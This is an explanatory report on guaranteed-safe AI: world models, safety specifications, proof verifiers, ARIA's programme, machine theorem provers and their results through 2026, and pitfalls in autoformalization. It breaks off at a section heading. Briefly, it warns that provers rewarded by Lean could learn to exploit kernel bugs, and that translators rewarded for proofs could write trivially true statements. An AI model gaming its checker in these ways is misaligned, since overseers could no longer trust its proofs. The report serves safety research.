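# Progress toward guaranteed-safe AI: technical milestones through 2025 and where they stand in 2026

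## What the framework requires and how progress is graded

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system may act only when it has a quantitative safety guarantee. This guarantee is a mathematical result, such as a proof that the chance of a defined harm stays below a stated number. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in their position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and several of them already had research agendas of this kind. They trace the architecture back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

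Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. Developers mostly judge an AI system by running standard evaluations and asking skilled people to provoke bad behaviour. Such tests can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. A good test record is also reliable only while conditions stay the same. If a driverless car has covered a million miles safely, and human drivers then start to treat such cars more aggressively, the record no longer shows how safe the car is. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the situation to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat easier than it is. The loads on a bridge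 are easier to specify than everything an AI system might do to its surroundings, and specifying those effects is a large part of what the framework requires.

### The definition

Under the paper's definition, the guarantee comes from three components, each with its own conditions. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. It should cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification, and err towards including too much. The safety specification formally defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model. It should encode society's own criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier establishes, relative to the world model, how far the system meets the specification. It may deliver a proof, a bound on a probability, or an asymptotic guarantee,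 which becomes exact only as computing time grows without limit.

One of the paper's eight example applications is a company that synthesises DNA to order. The specification requires the company's system to reject sequences that could help a customer make a pathogen or toxin and to accept those that could help medicine. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. When an order arrives, the verifier uses that model to check whether the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound, and the machine makes the sequence only if it does. (The paper lists no separate verifier for this example and puts the check inside a "bioengineering agent".) One difficulty is that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that, according to a footnote in the paper, nobody can deduce from physics alone, so the world model has to rest partly on data.

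Without a world model, a verifier could check only relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether an image classifier gives the same label to a slightly altered picture. Harm comes from the effects of outputs, so a specification about harm needs some account of those effects.

An appendix gives the definition in symbols. A policy $\pi$ turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. A world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and a verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ falls within a permissible range.

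The set in that definition handles Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. One distribution is enough when modellers know the odds, but otherwise the set contains every distribution they are unwilling to rule out, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. The paper suggests treating human behaviour this way. Modellers probably can't build an accurate and readable model of a person, but they can list the ways a person might behave and require the verifier to check that the guarantee holds for each one.

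A proof about a model holds in the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate. The paper gives a simple example. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million and 10,000 steps, this bound is about 99%. The main objection to the framework, which the paper also raises, is that it may not be possible to build models even that accurate for complicated domains.

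### The three scales

The paper ranks world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The middle and upper levels matter most for judging progress:

| Level | What the developer has |
|---|---|
| World-model level 2 (W2) | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough weight to particular human-made models |
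| W3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have audited in full |
| W4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
| Specification level 3 (S3) | Hand-written specifications of limited safety properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
| S4 | A specification in logic at the top level, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts |
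| S5 | A specification that AI has composed from parts, with human auditors for every part |
| S6 | Hand-written specifications of comprehensive safety properties, which take substantial effort to formalize |
| Verifier level 6 (V6) | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| V7 | The same, plus a search that looks first where failures seem likeliest |
| V8 | The same, plus a formula for how much a finite run has left uncovered |
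| V9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including the case of a proof that it is zero |
| V10 | A V9 proof short enough for people to read, understand and check |

A probabilistic causal model describes which things cause which others, and with what probability. A sound abstraction may leave out detail, but it has to allow for anything the underlying physics could do. Black-box simulators (W1), human judges who go by intuition (S1), and testing (V1 to V5) rank below these levels. At the top, S7 specifies everything humans might want in every context, and W5 replaces the world model with a requirement of safety in all possible worlds. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

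The definitions in the table are a safer guide to W levels than the framework paper's own example. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" places world models that engineers build by hand, as aircraft designers do, at W4 or W5. But a hand-built simulator usually comes with no proof that it soundly abstracts physical law, and without one it is W3 at best by those definitions.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" reserves the term "strong guarantees" for V8 and above because the guarantees at V6 and V7 concern a run that never ends. Any real evaluator has to stop, and at those levels it has no way of knowing how much the run has missed. V8 quantifies what was missed. If a run has left possibilities with a total probability of 2% unexamined, failures among them can add at most two percentage points to the failure rate. V9 limits the failure rate directly. V10 adds human readability, which the paper describes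 as unnecessary for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that no person could follow.

The definition allows asymptotic guarantees, so a system can count as guaranteed-safe with a verifier below V8, and therefore without a strong guarantee.

The paper has no timetable. Its example applications range from translating code between programming languages, a problem researchers had already solved in some simple cases, to stabilising the climate. Its closest thing to a forecast is a remark that a system that formalizes and proves the mathematical literature by itself may be achievable "in the coming years". A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included guaranteed safety by design among its research priorities. It cites the position paper and describes verifiable world models, including sound abstractions of physical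 law, as still challenging to construct.

### ARIA's targets

David Dalrymple was directing a programme on the same idea at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), set one testable target for each of three areas and framed each target as an answer to a sceptic.

The tooling area's target was a tool with which domain experts who are not mathematicians could write and refine models and specifications of systems such as power grids and epidemics. The models had to fit together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a grid model. The tool was meant to answer sceptics who hold that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The machine-learning area's target was a learned controller for a complex and significant system, with proved probability bounds, that beat uncertified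 baselines on both performance and resilience to adverse events, even if only in simulation. The controller was meant to answer sceptics who accept that specification is possible but expect a provably safe system to be uncompetitive. The applications area's target was an organisation that maintains such a system in production, to answer the worry that nobody would use one.

All this was meant to support a workflow that ARIA calls a gatekeeper. AI models help experts build a world model and a specification, and people review every change. Other AI models search for a proof that, for every starting condition in an infinite set, the system to be deployed will keep the probability of an unsafe sequence of events below some limit. Training shapes the system so that such a proof is easier to find. A formally verified proof checker then checks the proof, and the system is deployed only if the proof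 holds. ARIA has compared the guarantees it wants to those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The individual targets have no dates. The thesis sets the programme's final goal as a proof-of-concept demonstration in at least one narrow domain. This is a lower bar than production, but full deployment in that domain would have to be worth billions of pounds. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning area and renumbered the applications area, as Ammann explained in the May 2026 version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. That version puts the programme's end at the close of 2027. The original targets are still useful for measuring progress, no matter who meets them.

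Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised text of the same thesis, connected the machine-learning area to the position paper's scales. It set four objectives:

- World-modelling: AI that turns human language into formal language and back, and helps experts describe an operating environment and its specifications. This corresponds to W2 to W4.
- Coherent reasoning: AI that estimates probabilities within a world model without contradicting itself, at V6.
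- Safety guarantees: AI that verifies whether an action or plan meets the specification. Adding an adversarial search for the worst case gives V7, convergence bounds for finite runs give V8, and sound upper bounds with proof certificates give V9.
- Policy training: methods for training a high-performance policy together with a backup policy that takes over whenever verification fails. The backup gives up some performance for a stronger guarantee across more situations. Dalrymple assigned no level to this objective.

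Under the revised thesis, V7 counted as a route to a safety guarantee. V7 is weaker than the sound bounds in the earlier text and falls below the position paper's threshold for a strong guarantee. None of the thesis's objectives was tied to the specification scale, even though the world-modelling objective includes help with writing specifications.

### A sample specification

The earlier text of the thesis contains an example of what a safety specification might look like:

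$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\Big(\exists v{:}V\ \ \mathrm{Harmed}(v)\big(\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto\mathrm{AIController})(\omega)\big)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}(v)\big(\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto\mathrm{DoNothing})(\omega)\big)\Big) < 10^{-4}$$

In words: the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand. Term by term:

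- $\omega$ is one complete way for everything unknown to turn out. For a power grid it would settle the weather, the demand and the equipment faults. $\Omega$ supplies the probabilities of these outcomes.
- $\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto\mathrm{AIController})(\omega)$ is the course of events when the AI fills the controller's slot, $S$, and the unknowns turn out as $\omega$ says.
- $\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto\mathrm{DoNothing})(\omega)$ is the course of events under the same $\omega$ when the controller does nothing.
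- $\exists v{:}V$ means that there is at least one person $v$ for whom the rest holds: harmed in the AI's version of events, and ($\wedge$) not ($\neg$) harmed in the other.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over $\omega$. The statement in the brackets is either true (1) or false (0), so its average is the probability that it is true.

A hospital blackout counts against the AI if the AI's own switching caused it, but not if a storm would have caused it anyway. The probability that the AI's actions harm anyone in this way must be below 1 in 10,000. The limit is the same whether one person or a thousand are harmed, and lives the AI saves can't offset a death it causes.

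A controller that never does anything passes automatically, because the two courses of events are then identical and no one can be harmed in only one of them. The formula therefore needs a separate performance requirement. Appendix A of the position paper defines harm differently, and its definition can count inaction as harm. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Under that definition, an alarm that stays silent during a fire can cause harm if the default is that alarms ring. Somebody has to choose the default, and Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point that would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge" to implement in a complex world model.

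Most of the difficulty is in defining $\mathrm{Harmed}$. If it means a voltage outside a fixed range, the specification is S3. If a neural network decides what counts as harm, the specification is S4, and a full hand-written definition would make it S6. The limit of $10^{-4}$ also requires a very accurate world model, since the earlier calculation's 1% allowance for model error is a hundred times larger than the entire limit.

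### Proof certificates and proof assistants

The framework relies on AI to do most of the hard mathematical work, but trusting an AI's claim that an AI is safe would be circular. Proof certificates avoid this problem. A proof certificate is evidence for a claim that a small, simple program can check, however hard the evidence was to find. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 proves that 8,633 is composite. Finding the two factors takes longer than multiplying them, and for numbers with hundreds of digits the difference becomes enormous. A powerful, untrusted AI can likewise search for a safety proof, and its users need to trust only the checker.

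Most of the claims Dalrymple wants certified have the same form: for every setting of the parameters, if a physical system meets condition A at one time, the probability that condition B holds at a later time lies within a given range. The revised thesis also allows a weaker certificate, the record of a randomised algorithm's run. The checker confirms that the run was valid and that its random numbers match a public source, but a separate theorem has to establish that the algorithm gets close to the right answer.

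A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software for writing statements and proofs in a formal language. A small trusted core, the kernel, checks every step. In the notes *Lean*, from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Freer and Subramanian (2026) argue that Lean is a natural fit for AI because only the kernel, not the proof, has to be trusted.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones, which might exploit a loophole, and recommends stricter checks when the stakes are higher. Check marks in the editor mean that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof, but the proof may rely on an earlier theorem where someone left a placeholder instead of an argument. A command that lists the proof's axioms exposes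 such placeholders.

Comparator is a tool for checking proofs when the stakes are highest. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a proof that passes establishes the statement in the trusted file, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's checks. Users can add a second, independent kernel so that a bug in just one of them can't let a false proof through.

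None of these tools can check whether the statement in the trusted file means what its author intended. People still have to judge this property, called faithful formalization, and it matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them as machines take over the search for proofs.

### Capabilities and grades of evidence

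Taken apart in this way, the framework needs several capabilities, and progress on one says little about the others:

- Finding formal proofs. A machine has to prove statements of the size and kind that real systems generate, and a small checker has to accept the results.
- Translating informal statements into formal ones. The output has to mean what the original meant.
- Writing code together with its proof. Given a formal specification, a machine has to produce a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it.
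- Keeping verified software in real systems. The proofs have to survive changes to the code and cover the parts that attackers or accidents can reach.
- Building world models. Domain experts have to be able to write and audit models at W3 or better, with both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty in them.
- Proving probability bounds for systems that contain neural networks. The bounds have to reach V8 or V9 on systems large enough to matter.
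- Running the whole gatekeeper workflow in a real domain.

The levels measure how strong a guarantee would be. A separate scale of evidence, with four grades, measures how close the work is to use. A benchmark result is a score on a fixed set of problems. A prototype is a tool that people other than its makers can run. A demonstration is a working system in a realistic setting, and a deployment is a system in regular use. Ammann similarly distinguishes between scope, the kinds of system that formal methods can handle, and scale, which ranges from toy examples and isolated lemmas to maintained codebases that withstand change and attack.

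A result can rank high on one measure and low on the other. A V9 bound on a toy problem is a benchmark result, while a chatbot with millions of users and a standard test suite is a deployment at V2. Among ARIA's original targets, the modelling tool would be a prototype once outside experts could use it, the controller could reach a demonstration if its simulation were realistic enough, and only the applications target requires deployment. Benchmark results need the most caution because a benchmark for verified code usually supplies the formal specification along with the problem, whereas in a deployed system someone has to write the specification and keep it accurate as the system changes.

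## Finding formal proofs by machine

The framework needs a machine that takes a formal statement and finds a proof that a trusted checker accepts. This prover doesn't choose the statement, definitions or axioms. It can be unreliable, because the checker rejects wrong proofs and they waste only computing time. Developers rely on the checker in this way both when they train provers and when they run them. However, they learn little from a failed search, because the statement may be false or just hard to prove.

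### How a prover works

People usually write Lean proofs as a series of tactics, which are commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones until none remain. Induction, for example, replaces a claim about every whole number with two goals: the claim for zero, and the step from each number to the next. A language model can write one tactic at a time and read Lean's output after each, or it can write a whole proof before submitting it. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, works step by step. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, writes whole proofs.

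A step-by-step prover has to search, because most tactics don't lead to a proof. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a prover built by the company Harmonic, which searches in a similar way to AlphaProof. One model suggests tactics and also estimates how promising each position is, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A goal needs only one successful tactic, but a tactic that splits a goal into several succeeds only if all of them can be proved. The search therefore picks the most promising tactic and then works on the hardest goal it produces. The prover can also look for a proof that a goal is false, and drop the goal if it finds one.

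Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, explain how they trained a whole-proof model:

1. A general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads a formal theorem and plans a proof in ordinary language. It writes the plan in Lean as a chain of intermediate claims, with a placeholder where each proof should go.
2. A much smaller prover tries to prove each claim and may assume the earlier ones. If it succeeds with all of them, the pieces fit together into a proof of the theorem.
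3. The researchers pick out theorems that the small prover couldn't prove whole but could prove in pieces. They pair each proof with the plan behind it. Hundreds of these pairs teach the final model to get from an informal plan to a formal proof.
4. Over repeated rounds, the best current prover attempts problems that it hasn't yet solved. Lean checks the attempts, and the accepted proofs become training data for the next round. The intermediate claims serve as extra, easier problems.
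5. In a last stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes 32 proofs for each of 256 problems at a time. A proof earns 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Training then favours proofs that scored above the average for their problem.

Splitting theorems helps because the last stage compares each proof's reward with the average for that theorem. Suppose Lean accepts 4 of the 32 proofs of some theorem. The average reward is 1/8, so each accepted proof counts for +7/8 and each rejected one for −1/8, apart from some rescaling. If all 32 fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. Splitting such a theorem into lemmas, the smaller results on the way to it, produces problems that the model sometimes solves and can therefore learn from.

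Because Lean supplies the reward, training could also teach a model to exploit bugs in Lean. In August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a post-mortem on a soundness bug in its kernel. Such a bug can let Lean accept a false theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses the bug and concludes that Lean code written by AI is still important evidence, but that readers need to run some tests on it first.

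While working on a hard problem, provers keep splitting it into smaller ones, and some keep learning. AlphaProof generates variations on its target problem and trains on them. Aristotle retrains on its own failed attempts. ByteDance's Seed-Prover collects facts about the problem. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes its most compute-intensive setting, in which the system starts with about 5,000 conjectures, for instance that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After several days it has proved thousands of facts, and it uses a few hundred of them in the main proof. The facts it rarely managed to prove were often the crucial ones. *MechMath* (2026) describes a system that repairs a proof by replacing only the faulty parts with placeholders, proving those parts separately and putting them back.

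### The record to the end of 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six problems for school students. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three, and AlphaGeometry 2, DeepMind's separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they reached silver-medal level. In 2025 Aristotle solved five, enough for gold. Seed-Prover solved four by the organisers' deadline and a fifth afterwards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level that year, but with proofs in ordinary language, which human judges had to mark.

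Experts at both Harmonic and ByteDance still translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an unknown value, a language model first suggested candidates, so the provers started from finished statements.

Formal checking helped Aristotle reason correctly. Its informal draft for Problem 4 confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. Aristotle corrected the argument while translating it into Lean.

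Two benchmarks show the progress made during 2025. miniF2F has 244 test problems, mostly from school competitions. PutnamBench has about 660 from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest scores of the year and compares several provers' computing budgets.

| Prover | Published | miniF2F test | PutnamBench | Budget per PutnamBench problem |
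|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 88.9% | 49 of 658 (7%) | up to 1,024 attempts |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 99.6% | 331 of 657 (50%) | 18 days of one Nvidia H20 chip |
| AlphaProof | November 2025 | – | 56% | about 500 days of one Google TPU chip |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | – | 580 of 660 (88%) | 10 days of one Nvidia H20 chip |

By July miniF2F was of little more use, since Seed-Prover had proved all but one of its test problems. The best PutnamBench score in the table rose from 7% to 88% in eight months. Many old Putnam problems have published solutions, which the models may have seen in training. But Seed-Prover 1.5 also proved 11 of the 12 problems from the December 2025 competition within nine hours. Those problems were too new to be in its training data.

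Results were weaker on more advanced mathematics. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 80 of 100 algebra problems at the level of graduate courses, but 33 of 100 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond. Chen and colleagues attribute this to harder problems and to gaps in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mathlib's limitations also affect easier problems. Some of the hardest miniF2F problems for the first Seed-Prover were fairly simple on paper but relied on Vieta's formulas, which are school-level formulas relating a polynomial's coefficients to its roots and are awkward to use in Lean.

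Chen and colleagues also tried Seed-Prover 1.5 on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved 15, but they judged these relatively simple and concluded that their systems were still some way from helping with important open problems. They argued that research draws on many earlier papers, and that a machine would have to find the right ones, reason from them and formalize them.

### Open problems in 2026

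Provers got much further within months. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first large-scale test of formal provers on open problems. By May, their best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online catalogue of number sequences. These success rates are low, about 3% and 9%, but a wrong proof does no harm if Lean rejects it. A basic agent that alternated between a language model and Lean matched the Erdős results but cost more on the hardest problems. This suggests that much of the ability by then came from the language model, and that elaborate search mainly saved money.

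In September Anthropic's model Claude turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days. This shows that machines can produce enormous formal proofs, but it is little evidence about whether they can find new ideas, because mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true. Checking a proof that large is also a big job. The Xena post's author ran out of memory compiling the code, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

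In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by one of its unreleased models. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 of them in theoretical computer science. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could have problems. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

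But for about 38 of the theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found that the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. One paper sets out a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the Lean code covered every main theorem.

OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform, from November 24, has a much more complete Lean proof. The Fourier transform breaks a signal of $N$ samples into frequencies, and the standard fast algorithm, which dates from 1965, takes about $N\log N$ operations. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the new theorem concerns linear circuits. In a linear circuit, each gate forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available, and the cost is the number of gates. OpenAI proved that the cheapest circuit satisfies

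$$c\,N(\log N)^{1/2}\ \le\ \text{number of gates}\ \le\ C_\varepsilon\,N(\log N)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number, however small, and $C_\varepsilon$ is a constant that depends on it. The upper bound means that the standard algorithm isn't optimal in this model. The lower bound limits how much anyone can improve on it. Earlier lower bounds of this kind had needed extra restrictions, such as a cap on the size of the weights.

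The Lean proof covers both bounds but leaves out a corollary about multiplying polynomials. Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt it on an Apple computer in about four hours. Ikesan found no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. As a test, Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement to 1/3, and the check correctly failed.

On the same day, OpenAI released a 111-page paper claiming that the number of operations needed to multiply two $n\times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^{9/4}$, which would contradict a long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the accompanying Lean proof as partial. For *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the proof's 592 modules, and two separate checkers accepted them. According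 to the audit, OpenAI had not formalized the link to general Boolean circuits, the usual model of digital logic.

An Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. By November 21, more than 175,000 modules of that proof had passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers, according to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

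On December 2 Anthropic released Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains the background in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation has an eigenvector, a direction that it may stretch but doesn't turn. The line in that direction is an invariant subspace, because the transformation maps the line into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space also maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no.

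*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate kernels accepted the proof. The whole release contains only 3,753 lines of Lean. The auditors compared the formal statement with the original problem. They also removed the word "closed" from the formal statement, which makes it false, and the proof then failed. Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite answer. Specialists would normally have to compare the arguments line by line, but the machine-checked proof settles the disagreement, provided that Lean and Mathlib's definitions are sound.

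### From theorems to safety claims

Mathematicians had stated most of these problems precisely long before any machine solved them. Mathlib already contained Hilbert spaces and bounded operators, which helps explain why the counterexample could be so short. To prove a safety claim about a power grid, however, somebody first has to define the grid, its possible faults and what counts as harm.

Provers can work with unfamiliar definitions if someone supplies them. The first Seed-Prover solved 82% of a set of problems drawn from real formalization projects, which test whether a prover can use new definitions and notation. Aristotle worked through several chapters of a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao that defines its own integers and sets. It proved every exercise it was given except four, which turned out to be false. Results are weaker in combinatorics, where problems often introduce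 new concepts. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved only 48% of the problems in the CombiBench benchmark, but Chen and colleagues found significant errors in the benchmark's formal statements, and those errors may explain some of the failures.

AI can also write missing definitions, but this creates more definitions to check. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. A detailed model of a power grid could raise the same problem, and there would be no established theorem to compare it with.

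Contest problems also have answers that the organisers know, whereas a claim that a new controller is safe may well be false. If the proof fails, an engineer needs to know whether the controller is unsafe or the search was too weak. Aristotle gave an explicit counterexample for each of the four false exercises. For a controller, a counterexample would be a specific situation in which it breaks its specification, and engineers could use that to fix it.

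Some safety claims may not suit this kind of search. Ammann warns that it may be intractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, or to prove safety claims directly about a complex program with many processes running at once. ARIA's programme plans to use neural certificates for such systems. Existing benchmarks are also a poor test of proving claims about probability, which the framework depends on. Only 10 of the 325 problems in Ren and colleagues' benchmark are about probability.

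Even a perfect proof can leave out what matters in practice. OpenAI's Fourier theorem counts gates, but real programs spend most of their running time moving data and accessing memory. The theorem also allows weights that could be too large or delicate for a real computer. Maier calculates that, for a million samples, even an ideal implementation would save at most a factor of four or five, before the unknown constants, and expects practice to change very little. These omissions do no harm in a theorem about circuits, but a safety proof that left out an important cause of accidents could be dangerous.

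The checking tools also need work. Ammann points out that today's proof software was designed for human users, and wants a version that lets many AI agents work in parallel and rechecks only what has changed. If a safety proof were anywhere near the size of the Fermat proof, rechecking all of it after each small change to a controller would be impractical. People are also trying to make machine proofs easier to understand, which the framework requires only at V10. According to an early November headline in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs.

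At the end of 2025, finding formal proofs by machine was at the prototype grade. Anyone could download DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and Harmonic had opened registration for early access to Aristotle, which had proved several theorems missing from Mathlib. The evidence of strong performance came from competitions and benchmarks, and ByteDance's researchers thought open problems were still out of reach.

As of December 2026, the grade for mathematics is deployment. Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues report that researchers in five fields, from graph theory to quantum optics, are using their agent, and other systems have settled famous problems. The grade for safety claims about physical systems is still prototype. Machine-written proofs are now as large as such claims are likely to need, but all of these 2026 results are in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

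## Translating informal statements into formal ones

A prover needs a formal statement to start from. Autoformalization is the machine translation of informal statements, proofs or requirements into a formal language such as Lean. The hard part is keeping the original meaning, because Lean can't check whether a translation is faithful.

How hard the job is depends on what needs translating:

- A theorem statement. Mathematicians usually agree on what its words mean, so the translator mainly has to find the right definitions in a library.
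- A whole proof or textbook. The translator also has to fill in skipped steps and write missing definitions. One wrong definition can spoil every theorem that relies on it.
- An engineering requirement. "The valve must open when the pressure is too high" leaves out details that its author may never have settled.
- A notion such as harm. People disagree about what it covers, so there may be no agreed meaning to preserve.

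Guaranteed-safe AI depends mostly on requirements and notions such as harm, but most of the measured progress is in mathematics.

### Training a translator and a prover together

Dalrymple and colleagues outline a way to automate both translation and proof. Christian Szegedy, one of the position paper's authors, had proposed it in 2020:

1. A system indexes the literature of mathematics and computer science, so that AI models can look up related results.
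2. A language model extracts statements and definitions and translates them. It learns at first from a small stock of translations that people have checked, and from translating texts into formal language and back, where the result should match the original.
3. A prover that has trained on existing formal proofs tries to prove the translated statements.
4. A translation counts as correct if the prover succeeds and the formal statement helps to prove other results, as its informal original does. The translator then trains on the translation, and the prover trains on the proof.

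A proof in step 4 doesn't show that the translation is correct, because a mistranslation may be trivially true. If every proved statement earned a reward, the translator would learn to write trivial ones.

Most of the parts needed to translate informal statements and prove them formally now exist. Developers already train provers on the results of Lean's proof checks, and have released specialised translators such as Herald and StepFun-Formalizer. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) describes a system that trains one open model on translation and proof together. Automatic verifiers check that the code is well formed, that the proof is complete and that the formal statement keeps the original meaning. On 771 theorems with no public Lean version, the share the model got right within four attempts rose from 15.7% to 36.7%.

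AIProver checks translations for meaning, whereas Szegedy's plan relied on their usefulness. Usefulness is an imperfect test. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), a study of how to evaluate translations, discusses a method that tests whether later theorems follow from a formal statement, and points out that a statement can pass all of those tests and still differ from the original. Szegedy's plan is furthest from complete in scale, since it called for processing the whole literature and AIProver's data set has about 59,000 items.

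General-purpose models now translate better than the model trained this way. With AIProver's tools, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex scored 79.8% and 62.4% on the same kind of test.

### How a subtraction can go wrong

Take the statement "n minus 1 is less than n". A translator that assumes n is a counting number might write this in Lean:

`∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 < n`

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0 but no negative numbers. Subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. When n is 0, the statement therefore becomes 0 < 0, which is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Using integers instead would fix the statement. Adding the condition that n is greater than 0 would also fix it, but the statement would no longer cover zero.

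Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n$ is at least 3. This is false in Lean because its natural numbers include 0, so $a$, $b$ and $c$ can all be 0.

A mistake that makes a formal statement false tends to come to light, because nobody can prove the statement. It is more dangerous to make the statement too easy to prove. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a pump never takes more water than a tank holds, and writes that the level minus the outflow is at least 0. With natural numbers, this is always true. Even if the pump tries to take 50 litres from a tank holding 10, Lean calculates 10 − 50 as 0 and the condition holds, so the one-line proof guarantees nothing about the pump.

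Real translations contain errors of this type. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) discusses a textbook statement that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The book assumes that the matrices are invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but lacks the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

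### Measuring faithfulness

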